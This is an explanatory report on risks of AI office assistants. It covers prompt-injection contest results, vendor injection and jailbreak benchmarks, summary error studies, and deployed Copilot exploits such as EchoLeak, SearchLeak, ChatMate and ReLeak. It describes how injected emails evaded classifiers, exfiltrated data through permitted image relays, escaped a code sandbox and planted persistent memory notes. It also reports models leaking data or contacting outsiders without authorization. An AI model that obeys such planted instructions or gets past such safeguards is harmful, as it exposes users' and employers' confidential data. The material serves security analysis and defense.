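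About a third of the teams that tried to beat the judge at Level 4 succeeded, even though it caught 99.4% of working attacks. Repeated attempts explain much of this. If each working attack had an independent 0.6% chance of getting past the judge, a team with about 115 of them would have an even chance of getting at least one through. The 99.4% figure also includes attacks written to beat other defenses, while teams facing the judge could tailor their emails to it.

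Spotlighting stopped nearly every attack on Phi-3 when the context was long, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect this was because the model could not properly read the text that spotlighting had altered. If so, it would also write poor summaries of that text.

For the second phase, in March and April 2025, the researchers strengthened the detectors, stripped special tokens from the emails, told the model more clearly which text came from outside, and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defenses on in that phase. Because the researchers made these changes together, it's unclear from the contest which one helped most. The attackers had also improved. The original text classifier caught 60% of working attacks from the first phase but only 43% of those from the second.

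### The same attacks on newer models

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the collected attacks on models that had not been part of the contest. They counted an attack as successful if the model made the unauthorized tool call, even if a detector would have stopped the email first. The results are therefore not comparable with the figure of under 1% for complete attacks.

| Model | Attack success rate, one try per attack |
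| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, trained specifically to resist injection | 32% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning effort | 22.8% |

On older benchmarks, fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against SecAlign, and at most 0.2% had succeeded against GPT-5 on the benchmarks that test agents. These older benchmarks typically contain 100 to 1,000 attacks built from fixed templates, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. A model can learn to reject the templates and still be vulnerable to attacks worded differently, such as a friendly note about pizza.

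The attacks also worked outside email, succeeding 37% of the time when placed in a data file that GPT-4o was analyzing as a coding assistant. When another model rewrote the attacks for new goals, 28% of the rewritten versions made GPT-4o upload a file to an attacker's server and 45% made it delete calendar entries.

To test more recent models, the researchers distilled the successful attacks into 12 families of techniques and had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks. 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and 10 against GPT-5.2 (2%). The researchers did not revise the failed attacks, so a persistent attacker could expect to do better. An employer that runs its assistant on a smaller, cheaper model may be making it much easier to attack.

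### Figures from the model makers

Anthropic and OpenAI both now include a benchmark from Gray Swan in their system cards, the safety reports they publish on new models. Gray Swan is a security company that collects injection attacks in public contests. For each scenario, the benchmark estimates the chance that at least one attack works within a given number of tries, and the published rate is the average across scenarios. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, describe one of Gray Swan's contests.

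Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 tries. The rate for the older Opus 4.8 was 5.5%, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives a rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Attack success rate within 15 tries | Published by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
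| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |

OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's results differ between the two companies' tests, so the companies may have used different attacks or settings, which makes it unsafe to compare Astra's 8.5% directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. In each company's own test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 a tenth as often as against GPT-5.6 Sol, and against Astra about a third as often. This is weak evidence that Opus 5 resists injection better than Astra.

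Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's latest model in its class. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic also warned that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In November both companies released newer flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table is already slightly out of date.

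OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI system it built to attack other models. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for a related model from the same generation. If the tests were the same, GPT-6 Sol failed nearly 14 times as often as Astra (2.87% against 0.21%). In that case, an employer who knew only that an assistant ran on GPT-6 would know little about how well it resists injection.

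### Repeated tries

Attackers can easily send more emails, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In Anthropic's test, a single try against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If tries were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵), but the measured rate was 20%.

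Older Claude models show the same shortfall over longer runs. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for a late-2025 model. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for the February 2026 model Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen without extra safeguards.

| Model | Success in one try | Number of tries | Expected if independent | Measured |
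| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using the screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The most likely explanation is that successes cluster in some scenarios. Suppose 22% of scenarios are vulnerable, with each try working 14% of the time, and the rest are immune. The average single-try success rate is then 3.1%. At least one of fifteen tries succeeds in about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios, or about 20% of all scenarios, which matches the measured rate. These invented figures fit the data, but other combinations would too.

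Results for Opus 4.6 support this explanation. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attack attempts. When it operated a screen, an attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A company therefore can't treat the average as its own risk. A thief who sends 15 emails will probably succeed if the company's assistant is set up like one of the weak scenarios, but would never succeed against an immune setup, however many emails they sent. The company would need to test its own setup to find out which applies.

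### Attackers who adapt

A fixed benchmark measures how a model handles existing attacks, often written against an older model. It is a reasonable guide to how well the model will resist a criminal who reuses known attacks, but an attacker who studies the new model and revises each failed attempt can succeed more often.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had tested GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 in a copy of the Gray Swan contest, using scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.1 would have looked fairly safe from the human results alone.

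OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, so they may be strongest against that particular attacker. Astra's results are weak evidence of this. If each of GPT-Red's attacks counts as one try, a 0.21% failure rate would mean about a 3% chance of at least one failure in 15 independent tries, or less if failures cluster. On Gray Swan's attacks, many of which came from people, the measured rate was 8.5%.

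Another OpenAI test shows how much a model's resistance to attacks depends on the scenario. An agent with a browsing task had no internet connection but could open a simulated message board, where messages encouraged actions such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the setup to draw out bad behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, although a single attack in Anthropic's Gray Swan test had worked on it only 3.1% of the time. Astra opened the board but never followed the instructions.

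The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, estimated by the standard rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. However, attackers don't choose at random, because they look for cases that a test missed.

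### When the target is the summary

All the success rates from *LLMail-Inject* count only tool calls. If an email had made the assistant tell its user that the Halden payment was confirmed, the contest would have recorded a failure because the assistant hadn't sent a message. Gray Swan's benchmark also focuses on harmful actions, such as stealing or destroying data and making unauthorized payments. Actions are easier to score than summaries because a program can check whether the assistant sent a certain word to a certain address, while deciding whether a summary misleads requires comparing it with the source.

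The contest didn't count attacks that only deceive someone who reads a summary. NIST's catalogue records that planted text can produce false summaries, but we don't know how often this happens. The contest's rates could underestimate the danger, because an attacker who only wants to change a summary doesn't have to discover a tool's name or get its details right, and the assistant is already writing about the email. Forged summaries were one of the 12 families of technique that Abdelnabi and colleagues identified. Contestants used them to trigger the tool, but a thief who wanted to deceive Priya could stop once the assistant had copied the forged summary.

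On the other hand, reporting a false claim as the sender's may be easier for a model than refusing an instruction. A detector that scans incoming email could also catch the planted text, whatever its purpose, but a defense that checks only tool calls, as AgentVisor does, would miss it.

Researchers could measure this with the same mailbox by planting text meant to change one fact in the summary, such as a payment date, and having people or a second model compare the summary with the thread. They would also need a summary of the thread without the planted text, because the assistant sometimes gets dates wrong on its own.

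### Jailbreak tests

OpenAI tests its models against jailbreaks in two ways, both without the extra filters that protect its products. The first test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and hacking. Attacking models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. The second test uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than its earlier models on both tests.

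Jailbreaks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can keep the conversation going. In a Promptfoo test reported by VentureBeat, jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% when the attack continued over multiple turns. Office assistants allow such attacks because an employee can keep rephrasing a request after a refusal.

Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't always improve from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found both models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test using requests for help with evading biological screening. An early variant with the extra filters off rarely refused, while variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported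 the early variant's results, OpenAI supplied another variant that refused every request.

These tests are about dangerous knowledge. None of them tests whether an employee can get the assistant to reveal a colleague's confidential pay or promise a supplier something the company never authorized. The results may not apply to such cases, because a request for help with a weapon is suspicious whoever makes it, while a question about salaries is routine from the payroll manager and improper from almost anyone else. Model makers can also build biology filters that work for every customer, but they can't build a filter for each employer's private rules.

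OpenAI's test of direct attacks is closer to workplace use, because these jailbreaks target the developer's instructions, where employers usually put their rules. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of the attempts. That is encouraging for a clear rule such as "never reveal a salary". A rule against unauthorized promises is harder to apply, since the assistant has to recognize that "we'll make it up to you on the next order" is a promise.

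OpenAI's most office-like test places the model in email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but no jailbreak. Under the default policy on when to ask the user for approval, Astra leaked data in 4.5% of the relevant tests and contacted outsiders without authorization in 1.4%. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 8.8% and 8.4%. Leaks would presumably be more frequent if the user actively pushed for them.

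Access permissions protect pay data better than the model's refusal does. If Priya has no permission to open the salary file, the assistant can't retrieve it for her, however cleverly she asks. Permissions don't prevent unauthorized promises, because the assistant can make one without opening a restricted file. If Priya persuades it to offer Halden a discount the company never approved, only a filter or a person who reads the draft can stop the offer.

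## Experiments on the accuracy of summaries and drafts

An AI assistant can misreport a meeting even without a prompt injection or jailbreak. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask people to check summaries against their sources and mark the errors. Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) did this in *What's under the hood* with 35 meetings, including staged product-design meetings, academics' research meetings and parliamentary committee sessions. Five models each summarized every meeting. Four graduate students then answered yes-or-no questions about eight kinds of error, spending 43 minutes on each summary.

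### What meeting summaries leave out

The table shows the share of summaries that contained each of four kinds of error. LED, DialogLED and PEGASUS-X are older summarization models that the researchers trained on meetings, while GPT-3.5 and Zephyr are general chat models.

| Model | Key information missing or too thin | Invented or misreported facts | Wrong person named, or person left out | Unsupported conclusion |
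| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LED | 89% | 26% | 11% | 20% |
| DialogLED | 94% | 23% | 11% | 23% |
| PEGASUS-X | 97% | 37% | 40% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 14% | 9% | 3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 97% | 23% | 9% | 3% |

Omission was far more common than invention for every model. Because the sample included only 35 meetings, GPT-3.5's true rate of invention could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%, but even 30% is far below the 97% rate of omission.

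The 97% is less alarming than it looks. The students marked a summary as missing information if it left out something crucial or gave "insufficient detail about salient points", so one passage with too little detail was enough. The human-written summaries in this dataset average 70 words, for meetings of about 9,000 words, and almost any text that short will lack detail somewhere. The chat models also read each transcript in pieces, because their context windows were too small for a whole meeting. Current models can usually read a whole transcript at once.

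Saunders (2026), in *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something*, cites the 97% figure with a similar warning about its age, and argues that the exact number matters less than the pattern that summaries mostly fail by leaving things out. Kirstein and colleagues' data support that for the models they tested. The ratio of omissions to inventions can't be calculated from their data, because the students recorded only whether a summary had each type of error, not how many.

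The study has no separate rate for wrong action items. The students would have marked missing information if a summary of the Halden meeting left out Priya's task, and a wrong reference if it gave the task to Tomas. The 9% for GPT-3.5 therefore combines misassigned tasks, misattributed opinions and people left out of the summary.

A later paper, *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024), distinguishes total omission, where a key point is absent, from partial omission, where the summary mentions the point without capturing the detail. "Tomas raised a concern about the delivery" would be a partial omission. It is a poor summary, but a colleague who missed the meeting would at least know to ask about the concern.

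*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. It counts a wrong speaker and a wrong order of events as hallucinations, while Kirstein and colleagues count them separately, so the same summaries would have a higher "hallucination rate" under *DIAL-SUMMER*. One of its categories, wrong linking, covers real items joined incorrectly, as in "Marta postponed the April delivery to 26 March". Marta, the April delivery and 26 March all appear in the transcript, so a reader who searches for each of them will find it and may accept the sentence.

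### Wrong speakers, and what changes with email

Some attribution errors occur before the summarizing model receives any text. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes speech recognizers that join a short remark by one person to a longer one by someone else. If Tomas's "we have no second supplier" were merged into Marta's reply, the summary might report that Marta knew there was no alternative and postponed the payment anyway. Marta could then be wrongly blamed if Halden stopped the delivery.

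The summarizing model adds errors. It may complete one person's unfinished sentence with material from the surrounding conversation. When several people discuss the same topic, it may describe their views so generally that the differences disappear, for example by writing that Marta and Tomas both "discussed the timing of the Halden payment". The researchers changed their prompt, asking for more specific words and discouraging near-identical summaries of different speakers.

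Email threads should produce fewer errors of this kind, since every message has a named sender and needs no transcription. But replies quote older messages, and a later email may reverse an earlier one, so a model could report a date that appears in the thread but has been superseded. The meeting studies don't measure this. The document benchmarks below use articles and other web documents, so their rates are only a rough guide to how often email summaries contain errors.

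### Errors in the transcript

Transcription is hardest when people talk over each other at some distance from the microphone. NOTSOFAR-1, a research competition, tests systems on 315 recorded meetings. According to Saunders, the winning entry made errors in about 22% of words with one recording device and about 11% with several microphones. Marta's sentence about holding the payment until 26 March has 15 words, so a 22% error rate would mean about three wrong words in it. Losing "Let's" would do no harm, but transcribing "26 March" as "20 March" would change the decision.

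*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of this and related competitions, evaluates summaries as well as transcripts, because a language model can repair some errors in the words and the speaker labels. The repairs probably work best on words that are predictable from context. The model would have no way to correct "20 March" to "26 March" unless someone repeated the date.

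Transcription software can also invent speech. According to Saunders's summary of a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, during long silences the models sometimes produced text that nobody had said, and they did so more often in recordings with more non-speech. Meetings have plenty of silence, for instance while someone looks for a slide. The systems studied are now at least two years old, so the result shows that transcription can fail this way but is little evidence of how often current products do. A reader would have to check the recording to find an invented sentence, because the summary would match the transcript.

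An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers, including people with different accents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system gets 8% of the words wrong for each of four colleagues and 23% for a fifth whose accent it handles badly. If all five speak equally, the average is 11%, which matches the better NOTSOFAR-1 result. But the fifth colleague's contributions contain nearly three times as many errors as anyone else's, so the summarizer is more likely to misstate or omit what that person said. To detect this, an employer has to check transcripts speaker by speaker.

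### Two benchmarks that rank models differently

Checking summaries against their sources by hand is slow, so the large comparisons use software as the judge. Vectara, which sells hallucination detection software, runs a well-known leaderboard and gave it a harder set of articles in late 2025. Google runs FACTS Grounding, whose second version appears in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). An answer is "grounded" if the document supports what it states.

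| | Vectara's leaderboard | FACTS Grounding, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Summarize an article in at most a fifth of its length | Answer a question, summarize or rewrite, using only the document |
| Longest source | 32,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Judge | Vectara's own detection model | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with their scores averaged |
| A response fails if | The detector gives it less than 0.5 out of 1 | At least one claim lacks support, or the response doesn't properly address the request |
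| Refusals | Left out of the hallucination rate and reported separately | Count as failures |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's roughly 7,700 articles, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates rose with the length and complexity of the article.

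*The FACTS Leaderboard* reports FACTS Grounding scores, where higher is better, of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 54.7% for Grok 4 and 36.2% for OpenAI's o3. The margin of error is about two points, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are effectively tied. The developers of all these models have since released newer flagship models.

The benchmarks disagree partly because they treat cautious answers differently. "The company discussed a payment to a supplier" contains nothing false, so it should pass Vectara's detector, but FACTS would fail it for not telling the user anything useful. Models that write short, plain summaries therefore have an advantage on Vectara's list, because adding detail creates more chances for error. This may explain some of Flash-Lite's success, although it also did well on the first version of FACTS. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists its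 score on that version as 84.1%, close to the 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The choice of judge also affects scores, perhaps more than the task does. Version 2 of FACTS kept the prompts from version 1 but changed the judges and their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.2% on version 2, nearly 14 points lower than its preview scored on version 1. Most of that drop comes from stricter grading, unless the preview was much better than the finished model.

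Stricter grading isn't necessarily more accurate. Google compared its judges with human ratings of 320 answers, about 79% of which were rated fully supported. The published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 unsupported answers and wrongly failed 42 of the 252 supported ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. If the judges made errors at these rates on the benchmark, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%. That is only a rough ceiling, because the error rates probably vary from model to model. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% doesn't mean that a quarter of its answers contain an unsupported claim.

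A summary that gave the new payment date and the reason for it but left out Tomas's objection would very likely pass both benchmarks, because it would contain only supported claims and would address the request. The benchmarks measure invention and distortion, so their results can't show whether current models still omit more than they invent.

### Findings that grow in the summary

A summary can also go wrong by making a claim broader than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and looked for three changes:

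- a claim about a specific group becomes a claim about a whole category (from "11 of the 200 housings failed" to "Halden's housings are defective");
- a past result becomes a present fact (from "failed a first inspection" to "fail inspection");
- a description becomes advice ("purchasing should find another supplier").

The most frequent change was the loss of a number or quantity, as in the first example.

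Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. Results varied widely between models. Across the different tests, Llama 3.3 70B added broad conclusions in 69–73% of cases and DeepSeek in 26–67%, while the Claude models ranged from about zero to 20%. Several newer models did worse than older ones.

Asking ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies backfired, raising the number of medical summaries with broad conclusions from 65 to 80. Broad conclusions were far less common at a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random the word choice is. People who use a model through an office product usually can't change this setting.

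Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who summarize articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad conclusions, a figure based on an odds ratio of 4.85. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, that ratio would mean about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the share.

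The study's strict criteria count changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" as an error, although many careful writers would do the same, and the study didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. So the highest rates overstate how many readers would be misled. The comparison with human experts is more reliable, because the study applied the same criteria to both. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and models from different makers varied widely, so an employer would have to test its own assistant to know whether it still broadens claims this way.

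### How small error rates add up

Even if few of an assistant's statements are wrong, many of its summaries can contain an error. If 2% of statements are wrong and the errors are independent, a summary with n statements is free of errors with probability 0.98ⁿ.

| Statements read | Chance that at least one is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

About a third of 20-statement summaries therefore contain at least one false statement. Someone who reads one every working day has an 87% chance of reading at least one false statement in a week.

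Real errors aren't independent, but this can change the result only within limits. Suppose 100 summaries contain 20 statements each, and 40 of the 2,000 statements are wrong. If every error falls in a different summary, 40 summaries are faulty. If the errors are bunched as tightly as possible, two summaries are entirely wrong and the other 98 are correct. The independent case, with 33 faulty summaries, is near the top of that range. Bunching would help the office, because a summary that is wrong throughout is easier to notice than one false date among 19 correct statements.

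The same arithmetic helps in reading a leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro's summaries had a 13.6% failure rate on Vectara's test. If they averaged 20 statements each (an invented figure), about 0.7% of the statements would be wrong. A summary twice as long from the same model would probably contain an error nearly twice as often.

### Documents that models edit again and again

When drafting a report, an employee may have an assistant reorganize it, convert the figures, and then merge in a colleague's section, without rereading the whole text after each step. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces the closest available test of this, a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 that covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes and music notation.

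The researchers chose edits that a model can undo, so that they didn't have to write a correct answer for each one. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then in a fresh session merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts. The researchers used ten such pairs of edits, for a total of 20 edits, and after each pair a program compared the document with the original. The program penalized real changes but ignored harmless ones, such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g.

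The last column of this table shows what would have remained if each pair of edits had done as much proportional damage as the first pair.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Expected after 20 from the first pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

These three were the best of the 19 models, and they lost about a quarter of the content on average. The average loss across all 19 was half. The damage accumulated more slowly than the first pair of edits would suggest, probably because some documents are much easier to preserve than others and a passage that a model has already ruined can't get much worse. But the damage continued when the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60%.

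Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage came from sudden large failures, in which a pair of edits lowered the score by at least ten points. Over 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such failure. An employee who stops checking because the first few edits were flawless could easily miss a large failure later.

Conditions common in offices made the results worse. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% with documents ten times as long. Removing related but irrelevant files from its context raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, which suggests that retrieving too many files does some harm even when nobody has planted anything in them. Letting the models use tools to read, write and run code did not help, although the researchers used a basic setup and a commercial product may do better.

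The test is harsher than ordinary drafting in some ways. Few letters go through 20 substantial edits without anyone reading them, and each score includes the damage from undoing an edit, which a real user would rarely request. For a letter to Halden that an assistant revises once or twice, the scores after two edits are a better guide. The models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o, from late 2024, finished at 14.7%, and 16 months later GPT-5.4 reached 71.5%. But the best model preserved documents almost perfectly in only 11 of the 52 fields, and most models did so only for Python code.

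The kind of damage also changed as the models improved. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. The finding that meeting summaries omit more than they invent comes from GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries, and this change gives a reason to doubt that it will hold for later models, although editing is a different task from summarizing. Someone who knows the Halden contract might notice a missing clause because the numbering skips or the document is shorter, but a payment term changed from 30 days to 60 would leave the contract looking complete.

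## Attacks found in deployed workplace assistants

Security researchers have found ways to steal data through assistants that companies already use. The best-documented cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, beginning with EchoLeak. Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June. In this zero-click attack, an outsider sent one email, and the next time the recipient asked Copilot a suitable question, confidential data could leave the company.

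### How EchoLeak worked

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) retraces the attack from Aim's account. In terms of the Halden example, a thief sends Priya a routine-looking business email with no attachment, so the spam filter accepts it. Priya never opens it, but some days later she asks Copilot about a confidential project, and the search step collects the thief's email along with the company's own files.

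Microsoft had a classifier meant to detect text containing instructions for an assistant. It missed EchoLeak's instructions because they were worded as a request to the human recipient. Nothing then separated the attacker's email from the internal documents in the model's context. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive details in its context, and wrote them into a web address on the attacker's site. Website owners can see which addresses are requested, so any request for that address would reveal the details to the attacker.

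The next safeguard removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common link format in which the address is written separately from the words the reader clicks on. With only these two gaps, the thief would still have needed Priya to click the link. The thief avoided this by using an image, which the app loads automatically when it displays an answer.

The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the app could load content. The attacker's site was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of web pages was. The app requested the image from the Teams service, which then sent a request containing the secret to the attacker's site.

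Priya would have seen a normal answer, perhaps with a broken image. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so no source link would have led her back to the email.

Copilot could not send email on its own in this attack, but the app made the outgoing request while displaying the text. A defense that reviews only the tool calls a model proposes, like AgentVisor, would have had no call to send data to review. An assistant without permission to send messages may therefore still be able to leak them.

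Several safeguards together offer less protection than one might expect, because an attacker with a Copilot account can practice on one at a time. Aim's researchers got past the classifier and the link filter, then tried several Microsoft services until they found one that would pass the request on. Four independent safeguards that each stopped 90% of attacks would let through only one attack in 10,000, but once somebody has found a gap in each layer, the same email can pass all of them until Microsoft changes something.

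Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's recent changes strip images and the overlooked kind of link from outside email, and reportedly let organizations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. That restriction is effective, but blocking outside email would also prevent Copilot from summarizing an invoice from Ivo Brandt.

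Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being used to take data out of a production AI system. But Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Most of those attacks needed the user to click a link, and EchoLeak did not. He blames the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that answers questions about email has the first two by design, so the third is the easiest to remove.

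### Later attacks on Copilot

Researchers kept finding new ways out over the following eighteen months.

| Attack | Made public | What the victim did | How the data left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | An image address, passed on by a Teams service |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Clicked a link | An image address, passed on by Bing |
| ChatMate | August 2026 | Asked Copilot about a document | Code that escaped its isolated environment |
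| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot) | August 2026 | Clicked a link | A web page that Copilot fetched |
| ReLeak | December 2026 | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | An image address passed on by Bing, a link in a saved file, or code |

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that began with a link to Microsoft's own website, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to block it. Copilot's enterprise search ran the search term in the link as a prompt. The model received the attacker's words as if the user had typed them, so training it to rank instructions by source would not have helped.

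The second weakness was that Copilot displayed its answer as the model wrote it but neutralized dangerous formatting only when the answer was complete. By then the browser had already requested the image. Bing's image search was on the list of permitted sites and would fetch a picture from any address, so it could relay data to an attacker, as the Teams service had in EchoLeak. An attacker could have obtained security codes from email subject lines, meeting notes, or any file the victim was allowed to open.

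The *ChatMate* attack used Copilot's ability to run code. To analyze a spreadsheet or build a chart, Copilot writes a short program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how a malicious document made Copilot run code, break out of the sandbox and open a connection to the attacker. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reports that a single Word document was enough to get from the sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

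ChatMate let the attacker send Copilot a question, read the full answer and then choose the next question for as long as the connection lasted, whereas an attacker using EchoLeak had to decide in advance what to steal. An attacker who had never heard of Halden could first ask which supplier payments were due and then ask for the emails about the largest. Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution" and presents ChatMate as the first public example, while acknowledging that Reprompt, an earlier attack by the security company Varonis, used a closely related method.

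Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that ran a prompt in Copilot as soon as the page opened. The prompt made Copilot search the victim's connected accounts and send out what it found by fetching a web address. The attack affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product, so it matters to employers mainly when staff connect that product to accounts that hold work email or files.

A separate part of CoSnitch dealt with memory. Copilot Personal can store notes about a user for future conversations, and a web page with hidden instructions could add to those notes when the user asked for a summary. The planted note remained after a password change. It could still slant the assistant's answers months later, and a check of the current email or document would find nothing wrong. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a researcher's account of a conference talk, describes attacks on the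 workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that also used its memory and combined it with data theft. Microsoft has since patched these problems.

ReLeak came from the same team as EchoLeak, which had moved to Cato Networks when that company bought Aim. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published it on December 3. All three versions began, like EchoLeak, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved during an ordinary request. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, sets out the routes:

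- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Bing fetched the image. Microsoft patched this on November 15.
- Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's own background processing followed the link. Microsoft patched this on November 11.
- Copilot ran code that got around the sandbox's network block and sent the data directly. Microsoft patched this on September 17.

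Cato had reported the three attacks between July 29 and August 20, so each fix took between four and sixteen weeks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same patch dates.

The Bing route is the most telling of the three because closing one path evidently left a similar one open. Microsoft had declared SearchLeak fully mitigated by June 4, but nearly eight weeks later, at the earliest, Cato reported another way to get data out through Bing. The injection itself also still worked, as Microsoft's classifier stopped none of the three chains more than a year after EchoLeak had got past it.

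Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made." That is a fair judgment of the classifier, although ReLeak doesn't show how many cruder attacks the classifier stops. It applies less to the exits, because Microsoft can close each one completely once it knows about it, while nobody can yet block all injection. But the three exits ReLeak used came from Copilot's ability to display images, save files and run code, and any new feature that contacts another system could add a fourth.

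### How severe was SearchLeak?

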